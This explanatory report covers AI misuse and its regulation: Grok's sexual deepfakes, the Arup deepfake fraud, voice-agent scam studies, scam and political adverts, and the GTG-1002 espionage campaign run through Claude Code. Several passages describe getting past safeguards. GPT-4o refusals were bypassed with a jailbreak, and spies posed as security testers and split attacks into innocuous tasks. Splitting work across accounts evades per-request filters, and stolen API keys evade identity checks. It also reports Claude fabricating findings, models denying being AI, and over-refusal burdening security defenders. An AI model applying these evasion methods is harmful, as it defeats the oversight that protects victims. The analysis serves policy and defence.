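In more than three years, the Commission had fined only three companies under the Act, according to inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien*. One was X, which was fined €120 million in December 2025 over its paid verification badges, advertising records and limits on researchers' access to data. That case did not concern sexual images. X is challenging the fine in court, and *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reports that the US government applied in September to support the challenge. A hasty decision on Grok would face the same opposition, which makes the Commission's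 caution easier to understand.

Regulators can also use data-protection law. Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* describes investigations by the Irish and British data regulators into whether Grok's processing of personal data was lawful. Data-protection law could cover pictures that nobody shares, because it concerns what the company did with a person's photograph.

### The EU's ban on nudifiers

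On 2 December 2026 the EU began to apply a ban on AI systems, often called nudifiers, that create sexual or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child abuse material. The ban is part of the AI Act and covers selling a system designed to create such material, selling one without reasonable measures to prevent its creation, and using a system to create it. The rule on preventive measures matters most for general-purpose products such as Grok, because their makers can say they never intended them for undressing people.

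The EU ban has exceptions for people who have given explicit consent, for medical uses and for some non-realistic art, according to Entrevue's *Pourquoi l'Union européenne bannit les IA qui dénudent sans consentement* (2026). The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €35 million or, for a company, 7% of worldwide turnover. On the first day of the ban, the European Commission asked Apple, Google and Meta what they were doing to keep the banned apps off their services.

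The ban may not cover everything that caused the outcry over Grok. Attack of the Fanboy's *The EU is banning nudify apps starting in December* describes it as applying to pictures of a person's intimate parts or of sexually explicit activity. An altered picture of a woman in swimwear might not fit that description, and the counts of Grok's output included many such pictures.

It is also unclear what measures are reasonable for an open-weight generator, since users can remove those measures. Shultz and colleagues want the ban to cover both misuse of these models and sites that direct visitors to nudifiers. The Commission has published draft guidelines on how the ban applies and is accepting comments until 8 January 2027.

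### The American rule and the free-speech objection

The US Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Since May 2026 it has also required platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. Shultz and colleagues note that the UK now has a 48-hour rule too, while the EU's main laws set no fixed deadline.

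A deadline helps a victim whom a platform would otherwise ignore, but she first has to find the picture and report it. By then it may have spread far beyond the original post. The Act also covers nudity and sexually explicit conduct, so it probably excludes many of the milder pictures that Grok produced.

Fast removal puts lawful speech at risk. A platform that faces penalties for leaving up an illegal picture, but none for deleting a legal one, will tend to delete whenever it is unsure. Someone could exploit this by falsely reporting a news photograph or a piece of satire as illegal.

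When the UK opened its case, Musk objected more broadly that the country wanted to suppress free speech, according to PoliticsHome's *Ofcom Launches Formal Investigation Into X Over Alleged Grok Sexualised Imagery* (2026). Ofcom accepts part of this concern, saying that blocking a whole site could seriously affect freedom of expression and that the law sets a high bar for doing so. Blocking X would silence millions of people who have never used Grok to alter a photograph. The objection is much weaker against a rule that stops a chatbot from undressing strangers in images, because users could still criticise or mock the same people in other ways.

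X also argued in its defence that users were responsible. According to TechSpot, an X spokesperson said anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would "suffer the same consequences as if they upload illegal content". The company also said it removes such material, suspends accounts and has zero tolerance for child exploitation and non-consensual nudity.

The company shares responsibility for these pictures with the users who asked for them. X only hosts the photographs that users upload, but the company's own software made these pictures and its own account published them. xAI had also introduced a mode for sexual content months earlier, so it had good reason to expect such requests.

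### Whether Europe needed a new law

Vergnolle questions whether adding legal provisions is a better response than vigorously enforcing existing ones. The Digital Services Act already required X to identify and reduce the risks of its service, and she argues that this duty covered Grok because it was either part of that service or closely enough related to it. Proper enforcement of the Act should have made X address the danger before the feature appeared.

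Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped design the ban, takes the opposite view. In Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026), he says that the Commission lacked sufficient tools and perhaps determination, so he chose to ban the technology instead of reprimanding platforms.

Vergnolle has the stronger argument about X, which was already subject to the Act's strictest duties. But those duties apply only to the largest platforms, and Shultz and colleagues find most of the harm on small sites, many of them offshore. A small nudifier could therefore operate without having to produce a risk report. Existing law can also leave gaps, as in Britain, where Ofcom had no legal power to investigate private image generation.

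The new ban also depends on enforcement. Nine of the ten most popular nudifier sites in the EU were still accessible on the day the ban took effect, according to UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, citing Politico. Fifteen months after the deadline for appointing national authorities to enforce the AI Act, Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not appointed theirs, and eleven other countries had made only temporary appointments.

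## Impersonating people in video calls, phone calls and adverts

Impersonation for money, unlike a sexual deepfake, works only if the target believes it, so the target can stop the fraud by finding out who is making the request. The best-known example, a fraud against the engineering firm Arup, became public in 2024.

### The Arup fraud

In mid-January 2024 a finance employee in Arup's Hong Kong office received a message that seemed to come from the company's chief financial officer in the UK. The message called for a secret transaction, according to the South China Morning Post. The employee then joined a video conference, where he saw what looked like the chief financial officer and several colleagues. He had been suspicious at first, Fortune (2024) reported, but he put his doubts aside and made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million ($25.6 million). The money went to five bank accounts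 over about a week.

Everyone else in the meeting was fake. Before Arup was publicly named as the victim, Hong Kong Free Press (2024) reported that Baron Chan, a senior police officer, said the fraudsters had found video and audio of the executives on YouTube and used deepfake technology to imitate their voices. Arup later confirmed that the fraudsters had used fake voices and images, according to Computing's *Deepfake fraud costs engineering giant Arup £20m*.

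Chan said that the fraudsters had recorded the videos in advance and that the fake colleagues had no dialogue with the employee. He was speaking less than a week after the police received the report, before any arrest, so his account may have been incomplete. If he was right, the fraud did not need live face replacement, because the employee only had to sit through a meeting in which fake senior colleagues gave him orders.

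The fraud was discovered when the employee raised the matter with headquarters, according to the design magazine Dezeen. Had he done so before the first transfer, he would have stopped it. For large payments to new accounts, companies can require someone to phone the person who requested the payment, using a number from the company's own directory. A second signature might not have been enough, because a colleague who had watched the same meeting could have signed too. Arup declined to give details while the police were investigating, so it is unclear whether it lacked such a rule or the employee broke it.

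### Live faces and voices

Fraudsters can now impersonate people live as well as in recordings. Software can replace the face in a camera feed with someone else's, and change the speaker's voice, quickly enough for a conversation. The fraudster still does the talking, so they can answer questions.

The evidence that AI impersonations deceive people is stronger for voices than for faces. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which listeners mistook AI-generated voices for real speakers 80% of the time. There seems to be no comparable public test of how long someone using a fake face on a live video call can answer a suspicious colleague's questions before being caught.

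Some evidence on faces comes from people who have worked in scam operations. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders from scam compounds in Southeast Asia between 2022 and 2025. Most were trafficking survivors whom criminal gangs had forced to work there. The gangs specialise in romance-baiting, in which a scammer spends weeks building an emotional relationship with a victim and then steers them into a fake investment.

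In these scams, nearly all contact with victims is by text. Scammers rarely make video calls, and when they do, they use deepfake software or have a real person stand in briefly. Some criminals therefore find live face replacement good enough for short calls, but these scams don't depend on it.

### A voice agent that runs the whole scam

A scammer who uses face or voice replacement still has to carry on the conversation and take the money. In *Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams*, Fang, Bowman and Kang (2024) tested whether a model could do both. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o, which can hold a spoken conversation, tools for operating a web browser and short instructions for each scam. The agent could then alternate between talking to the victim and using a website, in the same cycle of tool calls as an ordinary assistant. GPT-4o sometimes refused to handle login details, but the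 researchers got around this with a standard jailbreak, a prompt that leads a model to ignore its restrictions.

The researchers played the victims and acted as though they believed the agent. They ran each scam five times and checked the outcome on the real website or app. For the bank scam, they confirmed that money had moved.

| Scam | Successful runs | Actions per success | Seconds per success | Cost per success |
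|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking over a Gmail account | 3 of 5 | 5 | 112 | $0.28 |
| Taking over an Instagram account | 2 of 5 | 4 | 77 | $0.19 |
| Transferring cryptocurrency | 2 of 5 | 16 | 122 | $0.12 |
| Transferring money from a bank account | 1 of 5 | 26 | 183 | $2.51 |
| Posing as the tax authority to get a gift card | 1 of 5 | 13 | 86 | $0.17 |

The agent succeeded in nine of 25 runs, or 36%. The rates for individual scams are very rough, since one success in five runs is compatible with a true rate from under 1% to about 72%, so the table does not reliably show which scam is easiest to automate.

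In many of the scams, most failures came from transcription errors. In the Gmail scam, for example, the agent misheard a username or password but completed the other steps. The bank's complicated website caused other kinds of mistakes. Even in the successful transfer, the agent had to retry several failed steps.

The costs in the table don't include failed attempts. If a failed bank transfer costs as much as a successful one, a scam that works one time in five costs about $12.55 per success. That is still much less than a thief could take from a bank account.

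### Whether people would believe it

Because the simulated victims always cooperated, the 36% success rate measures only how well the agent handled the conversation and the website. Suppose an agent phones 10,000 people, and 100 of them give it their login details and security code. At that rate, it would complete the scam on 36 of them. A human accomplice who took over the website steps might succeed with most of the 100, so the scammer's income depends mainly on how many people cooperate.

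*On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024) tested voice phishing ("vishing") by an automated caller named ViKing. It spoke with 240 people playing a company secretary and tried to get information such as a password or the chief executive's direct number. It succeeded with 124 of them (52%). In the first wave, where participants had only been told to act professionally, 46 of 60 gave the information away, compared with 20 of 60 in the fourth wave.

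The paper treats these results as support for training people to recognise such calls, though a third of the last group still failed. Real secretaries might disclose less, because the role-players were guarding invented secrets and lost nothing by being helpful. But ViKing used 2024 technology, and newer voices may be more convincing.

Gressel and colleagues ran a longer test of persuasion, but by text. For a week, 22 people chatted with two partners, without knowing that one was a language model. Participants reported trusting the model more than the human operator, and 46% complied with the model's request, compared with 18% for the human's. If both partners made a request of everyone, the gap is about six people. Workers in scam compounds may also be more practised than the human operators in the trial.

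Three content filters, from Meta, Google and OpenAI, detected none of the romance-baiting conversations. A filter has little to detect in a friendly message about someone's day, because the harm appears only when the scammer asks for money weeks later. The major vendors' models also denied being AI when a user asked.

### Have criminals automated their calls?

There appears to be no well-documented case of a model running a criminal phone call alone from the greeting to the theft. Fang and colleagues wrote in 2024 that, to their knowledge, autonomous voice scams were not widespread because the technology had not been good enough. That explanation is weaker now, because models probably mishear passwords and get lost on websites less often. The researchers also expected future agents to do at least as well as theirs. But nobody seems to have published a repeat of the experiment with 2026 models.

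The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that such calls are rare, because the victim may never realise that the caller was a machine. Researchers know little about how people judge whether a voice is authentic. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) points out that earlier work on automated scam calls did not examine this, and mainly measured whether the attacks succeeded, whether they got past the model's safeguards and how much they cost.

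Scam gangs already use language models for tasks such as translation, and they have a strong reason to automate more. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff made first contact with victims and built trust with them, and senior staff then took over to extract money. A model could do much of the first stage, and it wouldn't need food, guards or a building that the police can raid.

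However, Gressel and colleagues also say that gangs might not automate everything, because their existing methods are very profitable and they may not know how to reorganise thousands of workers around software. Gangs are more likely to start by having each worker use a model to handle more victims. That would be hard to see from outside, but it could still increase the number of people the gangs contact.

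### Investment adverts with a celebrity's face

A fraudster can reach far more people with an advert than with a phone call, and those who respond have already shown some interest in the offer. A typical advert is a fake video of a public figure claiming to have grown rich from an investment. Clicking on it usually leads to a fraudulent site that pressures visitors to enter their payment details.

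The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, published on 3 December 2026, reports that millions of scam adverts on Facebook and Instagram were shown billions of times in the EU. According to Help Net Security's *Meta risks hefty EU fine over millions of scam ads* (2026), Meta identified scam adverts as a risk in each of its first four annual reports under the Act, and the risk stayed largely the same throughout. The Commission also found that Meta did too little to detect fake accounts that post scam adverts in bulk, and that its tools for reporting them were inadequate.

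Meta rejects the findings. It says that it took down more than 159 million scam adverts in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them. These figures cover only the adverts that Meta took down, so they don't show what share of all scam adverts it removed. Meta could also have shown an advert to thousands of people before removing it, even if nobody had reported it.

The Commission's figures also don't separate adverts that use AI from the rest. A scammer can make an advert without AI by putting a celebrity's real photograph beside an invented quotation.

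For this reason, the Commission's most useful demand may be that Meta verify who is behind each advert. The check works equally well whether the video is a deepfake, an edited interview or a genuine clip of an actor. *Meta faces fines* (2026) reports that the Commission also wants Meta to let users report suspected scams in bulk and to exchange warnings with banks. However, criminals can buy or borrow identities to get past verification. Gressel and colleagues found that scam workers already register social media profiles with purchased identities.

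The findings are preliminary, and Meta can still respond before the Commission decides. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide annual turnover. Meta's revenue in 2025 was more than $200 billion, according to WPXI's *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads*, so the maximum fine would be more than $12 billion.

### Deepfakes in the 2026 US campaign

Political campaigns use some of the same techniques openly. By mid-October 2026, the Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks election advertising, had identified at least 220 US political adverts made wholly or partly with AI. Sponsors had spent more than $137 million on them, compared with less than $50,000 in the 2024 election cycle (Greenwood, 2026, *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*). The adverts ran in 34 states, and 81% came from Republican advertisers.

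Not all of the adverts counted are deepfakes. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) explains that researchers looked for AI visuals of any kind, as well as videos showing people doing or saying things they never did or said, so an advert with an AI-generated sunset could count. The spending figures are estimates for whole adverts, so an advert that cost $1 million to run adds the full $1 million even if AI produced only three seconds of it.

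The count is almost certainly too low, because the researchers find these adverts through news reports, disclaimers and their own viewing, and will miss many subtle uses. The comparison with 2024 is also less reliable than it looks, because the project described its tracking of AI adverts as a new line of analysis in May 2026. But closer attention could hardly explain the whole increase, because the total rose from under $20 million in May to nearly $80 million by early September.

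The Republican Party's Senate campaign committee released a video that appeared to show James Talarico, the Democratic candidate in Texas, reading his old posts aloud. PolitiFact found that the footage was fake but the posts were real. The video also included comments that Talarico never made, according to International Business Times UK's *$137M AI Ad Deluge Hits US Midterms* (2026). Viewers who know the footage is synthetic may still be unable to tell the real quotations from the invented ones.

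A label disclosing the use of AI still leaves viewers to work out which parts of an advert are false. For example, an advert against Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic Senate candidate in Michigan, carried an AI disclaimer. It showed him laughing at cards with slogans such as "Death to America" and included what the news agency AFP called a fabricated family photograph.

Only 27% of the 220 adverts had a disclaimer. The true share is probably lower, because the researchers search for disclaimers, which makes them more likely to find adverts that have one. Thirty states require some kind of label, but no general federal law does. In *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, Franz and Ridout (2026) partly blame this patchwork of laws for the lack of disclosure.

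Campaigns could always hire actors or quote an opponent out of context, so AI's main effect may be to lower costs. Fred Davis, an advert maker, has said that AI can generate a scene for $200,000 that would once have cost $2 million to film. Smaller campaigns can now afford scenes they couldn't before.

It is much less clear whether the adverts change votes. Travis Ridout, one of the Wesleyan project's directors, told CBS News that a fake image can stick in the mind even when people know it isn't real. This is plausible, but spending totals can't be used to test it. The adverts also carry a risk for the sponsor, since 95% of likely voters in a survey said it was unacceptable to make a video of an opponent saying something they never said. Talarico's own adverts now end with a statement that they were made by humans, not AI.

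### How much fraud depends on AI

Official estimates of fraud losses are large but usually don't count fraud that uses AI separately. Fang and colleagues cite the attorney general's office in Washington, DC, which estimated that phone scams cost Americans up to $40 billion a year. Infokava's *EU accuses Meta of failing to protect Facebook and Instagram users* reports an estimate by Henna Virkkunen, the responsible EU commissioner, that Europeans lose more than €4 billion a year to online financial scams. Neither figure shows how much of the loss AI caused.

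The Arup fraud is one of the largest known deepfake frauds, but it would take more than 1,500 frauds of that size to reach $40 billion. Most phone scams need only a plausible story and a frightened or hopeful listener, and people lost money to them long before anyone could clone a voice.

Companies that sell protection against deepfakes report more dramatic numbers. In CBS News' *AI deepfakes pose risks to consumers, voters and others, security experts warn* (2026), the identity-checking company Veriff reports that deepfake-related fraud attempts against businesses rose 300% in a year. Deepfakes could still be involved in only a small share of fraud attempts, since going from one attempt in 1,000 to four is a 300% rise if the total stays the same. The increase could also come from new customers or better detection, and it measures attempts rather than losses.

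Veriff may well be right that deepfake fraud is increasing, since the tools are cheaper and better. But the company gains from alarming its customers, and its figure doesn't show that AI accounts for a large share of fraud. AI's largest effect on fraud may come from text. A language model that lets one scammer hold twice as many conversations could raise losses without any deepfakes, and those losses would appear in the statistics as ordinary fraud.

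### Spotting the fake or checking the caller

The usual advice for spotting a deepfake is to look for strange skin, hair or teeth. The security company Veriff found that people rely on such signs, but generators are getting better at avoiding them. In one of its tests, 70% of people mistook a deepfake video for a real one. Doppel, another security company, says only 8% of people in a test realised that an AI agent was calling them. Both companies have an interest in poor results, but independent research on voices also suggests that people struggle to recognise fakes.

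As with news footage, suspicion can spread to genuine material. When rumours circulated this year that Senator Mitch McConnell had died, an authentic photograph from his hospital bed did not end them, because some people suggested it had been manipulated.

People who check a caller's identity through a second channel don't have to judge whether the picture or voice is fake. Someone who gets a call from a relative in trouble can hang up and phone the relative's usual number. In its commentary on the report by Bengio and colleagues, the law firm Hogan Lovells recommends that companies also use a second channel to verify payments, changes to a supplier's bank details and password resets. It also suggests requiring two approvals and slowing down first payments to new accounts.

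Confirming payments to new accounts costs little. A company that makes 50 such payments a month and spends ten minutes checking each one would spend 100 hours a year, or $5,000 at $50 an hour. Arup lost about 5,000 times that amount.

The second channel has to be one the fraudster doesn't control. A number given in the suspicious message is useless, and a criminal who has broken into an executive's email can answer a confirmation sent there. In the experiment by Fang and colleagues, the bank had already asked for a code sent to the customer's phone, but the simulated victim read it out to the agent. Phoning the bank on the number printed on the card would have exposed the scam.

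A company also has to let junior staff question senior people. The request at Arup included an instruction to keep it secret, which discouraged the conversation that eventually revealed the fraud. A finance clerk is more likely to call to check a request if the rule applies to everyone and the real finance chief has never complained about it.

Romance-baiting is harder to stop this way, because the person the victim trusts never existed and every number the victim has for them reaches the scammer. The victim's bank may then be the only outside party able to intervene. It can delay a first payment to an unfamiliar account and ask what the money is for, though this will also annoy honest customers making legitimate payments, such as for a car.

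## A spying campaign run through a model's access to tools

Fang and colleagues' voice agent could move money out of a bank account because they had given it a web browser. In 2025 a group of spies gave Anthropic's model Claude tools for breaking into computer networks. Anthropic disclosed the campaign that November and named the group GTG-1002. The campaign is the best-known misuse of a tool-using agent, and nearly everything public about it comes from Anthropic.

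### Thirty targets and a handful of break-ins

Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, according to its report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions and did not name the victims.

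The operators connected Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to security-testing software, most of it freely available. They also built a program that divided an attack into small jobs, gave the jobs to several copies of Claude and kept track of the results.

Human operators chose the targets. Claude examined each target's network, looked for weaknesses and wrote up its findings. An operator then decided whether to go ahead with the break-in. The operators also approved the use of stolen login details and made the final decision about which data to take. Between these decisions, Claude worked through the victim's systems, sorted stolen data by its value to an intelligence service and kept records that let another team take over.

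Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of this tactical work. In one example, the model worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. In another, the model worked for two to six hours and a person for five to 20 minutes. People accounted for at most about 14% of the time in these examples, and closer to 4% if the longer reviews went with the longer jobs. Anthropic based its overall estimate on the pace and pattern of the requests, which peaked at several per second, but did not publish the calculation.

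Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up. It presented login details that did not work and described some public information as important discoveries. The operators therefore had to check its results, which Anthropic considers a remaining obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Anthropic trains Claude to refuse this kind of work, but the operators posed as employees of a legitimate security firm that was testing defences. The sustained activity triggered Anthropic's detection systems. Over the next ten days, the company banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It did not say how long the campaign had run before it was detected.

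### What tools add to written advice

When a model only gives advice, the person asking has to carry out each step, notice when it fails, describe the failure to the model and try the next suggestion. This takes some skill, and few people could do it on more than one or two networks at a time.

An agent with tools does all of this itself and may need only an error message to correct a mistake. Several copies can work against different targets at once.

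If each stage of an attack took the model four hours and took an operator ten minutes to review, one operator could review 48 stages in an eight-hour day, or 192 hours of the model's work. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, gave a more modest estimate in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, saying that the work would otherwise have taken a team of about ten people. The model therefore mostly saved the attackers labour, since nothing in Anthropic's account seems beyond the ability of a larger team of skilled hackers.

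This kind of feedback corrects only mistakes that cause a visible failure, such as a command that returns an error. It doesn't correct a summary that exaggerates the value of a stolen file, so the operators still needed people who could recognize such mistakes.

### Why each request looked harmless

Many of the tasks in a break-in are also routine work for a company's own technicians, who list the machines on its network, check whether a login still works and sort the contents of a database. According to Anthropic, each task that the framework gave to Claude looked legitimate in isolation. The tasks were criminal because the network belonged to someone else and because together they made up a break-in, and a filter that examines one request at a time cannot detect either fact.

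Counting suspicious requests over time makes it much easier to distinguish spies from honest security testers. Suppose, for illustration, that a filter flags 1% of a tester's requests and 3% of a spy's. A single flag is weak evidence of spying, and blocking every account after one would soon shut out nearly all the testers. Over 1,000 requests, a tester would collect about ten flags and a spy about 30. If the flags occurred independently, a rule that selected accounts with 20 or more would catch about 98% of the spies and fewer than one in 200 testers.

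Looking at more requests can still allow a quick response, because an agent making two requests per second makes 1,000 in just over eight minutes.

But if a spy divided the same work among ten accounts, each account would make 100 requests and collect only about three flags, compared with one for a tester who made as many requests. Chance would often hide a difference that small, so the provider also has to work out which accounts belong to the same operation.

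### The case against Anthropic's report

Many security researchers thought Anthropic had overstated its claims without giving defenders enough useful information. Their main complaint was that the report contained no indicators of compromise, which are traces, such as an attacker's internet addresses, that let other organisations check whether the same group has attacked them. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, wrote that the group's techniques were all off-the-shelf and that existing defences could already detect them. A consultant quoted by The Stack summed up the report as "90% Flex 10% Value". BleepingComputer asked for technical information about the attacks and got no answer.

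Klein told CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared indicators with technology firms, research laboratories and others that have information-sharing agreements with it, but did not want to release them publicly. This partly answers the complaint, because those organisations can search for the group, but it doesn't help anyone else check Anthropic's account.

SC Media also questioned the attribution to China, which Anthropic's report did not explain and no government intelligence agency had publicly confirmed. Klein later gave some reasons for it, saying that the group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state hackers and that its targets matched the interests of China's Ministry of State Security. Klein also said the group mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday.

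The other main dispute was about autonomy. Anthropic had said it believed the campaign was the first documented case of a cyberattack "largely executed without human intervention at scale". Jen Easterly, a former director of the US government's cybersecurity agency, objected that outsiders still didn't know which tasks AI had sped up, how often people had to step in or how reliable the results were. CyberScoop counted at least four points in Anthropic's diagram where a person checked Claude's work or sent it back. Klein accepted much of this. He said the operation was "not fully automatic or fully agentic" and that the hardest part was building the framework, which people did.

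The estimate of 80% to 90% appears to cover only running the attacks. If it included building the framework, the human share would be larger, perhaps much larger. The critics are therefore right that Anthropic's headline claim was too strong. But the group had to build the framework only once, so the human share would shrink with each further target.

SC Media put the success rate at roughly 10% to 17% of targets, taking "a handful" to mean three to five. The targets' defences may have worked, or the method may have been weak. The rate is hard to judge without knowing how often human teams break into similar organisations. A spy agency might be content with four successes out of 30 if the failures took up little staff time.

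Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, wondered why Chinese state hackers would use an American company's model when they could have built something in private. She suspected they wanted the publicity, as a message to Washington. A simpler explanation is that Claude was good at the job. Other attackers with no obvious wish for publicity have used it since, including suspected Russian spies.

### Simulated attacks with no human help

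The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has since measured how far a model can get through an attack without human approval at each stage. AISI built a simulated company network of about 20 machines. Taking full control of the network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network, so the test leaves out the initial break-in.

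AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave results for a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed the attack in six of ten attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in three. With so few attempts, the rise from three to six could be due to chance. The newer version also completed a second simulated attack in three of ten attempts, which is a better sign of progress because no model had completed that attack before.

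AISI also measures shorter tasks by how long they take a human expert. In February 2026 it estimated that the length of tasks models could complete 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did considerably better than that trend predicted, although AISI had only six tasks of eight hours or more to test them on.

These results make a largely autonomous attack more believable in 2026, but they don't show that Claude worked mostly alone in September 2025. The simulations were easier than a real attack because no defenders responded and the model wasn't penalized for actions that would have set off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. It planned to add active defenders, but as of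 25 November 2026 its list of posts included no results from such a test.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a test on real, current software, with no flaws planted for the model to find. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges and 30% of the medium ones, compared with 14% and 15% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

In several 2026 incidents, laboratories' own agents reached outside systems. These incidents, including the one AISI disclosed after a routine cyber test, were malfunctions rather than misuse, because nobody intended the harm.

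### The same method in other hands

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes misuse that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. The company says GTG-1002's way of working had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, helped by free software that does much of what the group's framework did. The table shows four of the cases.

| Attacker | Targets | Result |
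|---|---|---|
| Suspected Russian state spies | More than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe | Took email records from at least eight organisations |
| Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | About 50 organisations | Broke into an education-technology company and a retailer, and took citizens' records from a government agency |
| A lone French-speaking activist | 42 organisations linked to European politics | Got inside at least 14 |
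| A Russian-speaking criminal | About 30 AI companies in four days | Never reached the unreleased Claude model it wanted |

The activist got into a third of the targets, at least about twice GTG-1002's success rate. Political parties and think tanks are probably easier to break into than large technology companies, so the higher rate doesn't show that the method had improved. The campaign does show that one person could attack more organisations than GTG-1002 had.

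In another case, affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters used AI agents to do nearly all the work of breaking into a software provider and stealing data belonging to about 200 of its customers.

People still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them. Anthropic points out that more autonomous attacks are not always more harmful, since a person directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins. It adds that none of the operations depended on an entirely new technique, although the activist exploited a previously undocumented software flaw.

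Anthropic reached a related conclusion from 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. The high-risk attackers now differed from the others in how they organised the model's work rather than in technical skill.

The evidence for these cases is somewhat better than for GTG-1002. Anthropic published indicators of compromise for several of them, which addresses Beaumont's main complaint. Microsoft had also described one of the Russian group's methods in July 2026, so evidence of that activity does not come from Anthropic alone. But only Anthropic has assessed how much of the work the model did. The company also chose these cases because they were notable, so they don't show how common such attacks are.

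### Monitoring accounts and checking identities

After the GTG-1002 campaign, Anthropic improved its classifiers for cyber misuse and began developing systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier. It has since extended its monitoring to the behaviour patterns that distinguished the high-risk attackers among the 832 accounts.

Identity checks can make it harder for a banned user to return under another name, and can let a provider treat a hospital's security team differently from an anonymous customer. In February 2026, OpenAI introduced Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme that gives verified users fewer refusals on security work. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes the current version, Daybreak. Users must make legal declarations about their work and accept monitoring. Since 1 September, individual members have also had to use a hardware security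 key, a small device that makes it harder for a thief to log in to their account.

A thief can avoid these checks by stealing an API key, a code that lets a program use a customer's account without anyone logging in. The thief's requests then appear to come from a customer the provider has already approved. The French-speaking activist ran the entire month-long campaign on stolen keys, and a ShinyHunters affiliate used one victim's key for about three weeks.

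Monitoring can still help, because a thief is likely to use the account differently from its owner. If a furniture shop's chatbot account starts examining government networks, the provider has good reason to suspend it, even if it carefully checked the shop's identity. But the stolen keys worked for weeks, which suggests that neither Anthropic nor the keys' owners noticed the misuse quickly.

### Who can use Astra's cyber functions

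A provider can also keep a model's strongest cyber functions from most users, as OpenAI has done with GPT-6 Astra, the first model it has placed at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. *Path to Astra* (2026) says that with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

OpenAI released Astra in September 2026, but Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get its most advanced cyber functions. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the group included the US government and others who protect critical infrastructure, but declined to name the organisations. OpenAI plans to widen access through Daybreak once it is confident in how the model performs.

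The version for everyone else has stricter safeguards. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around them, Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The National CIO Review's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Reaches ‘Critical’ Cybersecurity Level*. This is a large improvement, but an agent can make thousands of requests, so OpenAI would still need to monitor the accounts of people who keep trying. The figures are also little evidence of how well the safeguards handle requests that look harmless one at a time, because a filter may not recognise those as prohibited.

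These safeguards don't bind someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best open-weight model it tested, GLM-5.2, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. A full attempt at the 32-step attack cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which didn't get as far.

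Restricting Astra may therefore give defenders only a few months' head start. It could be longer, because AISI compared GLM-5.2 with models that came before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Those two models brought a jump in ability, and open-weight developers may take longer to match them.

### What security workers lose

Security workers need many of the same abilities as attackers. They have to find a flaw before they can fix it, and they often have to show that someone could exploit it before anyone will prioritize the repair. A model that refuses to help with attacks will therefore refuse some defensive work too. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many security workers were getting high refusal rates from the leading models.

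OpenAI acknowledges that its safeguards can block legitimate work, and its own figures suggest that a user's level of access makes a large difference. It measured how often models completed advanced requests, such as developing a working exploit. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them for ordinary users and 2.0% for members of Daybreak Blue, the programme's first tier. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a specialised model available only in the second tier, Daybreak Red, completed 95.0%.

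A Blue member who needs this kind of help will therefore get almost none. OpenAI intends the first tier for other tasks, such as reviewing code and responding to attacks, and recommends it for most defenders. But it promises that Blue membership removes the filters that screen cyber requests. The score rises by only half a percentage point, so most of these refusals must come from the model's training rather than the filters.

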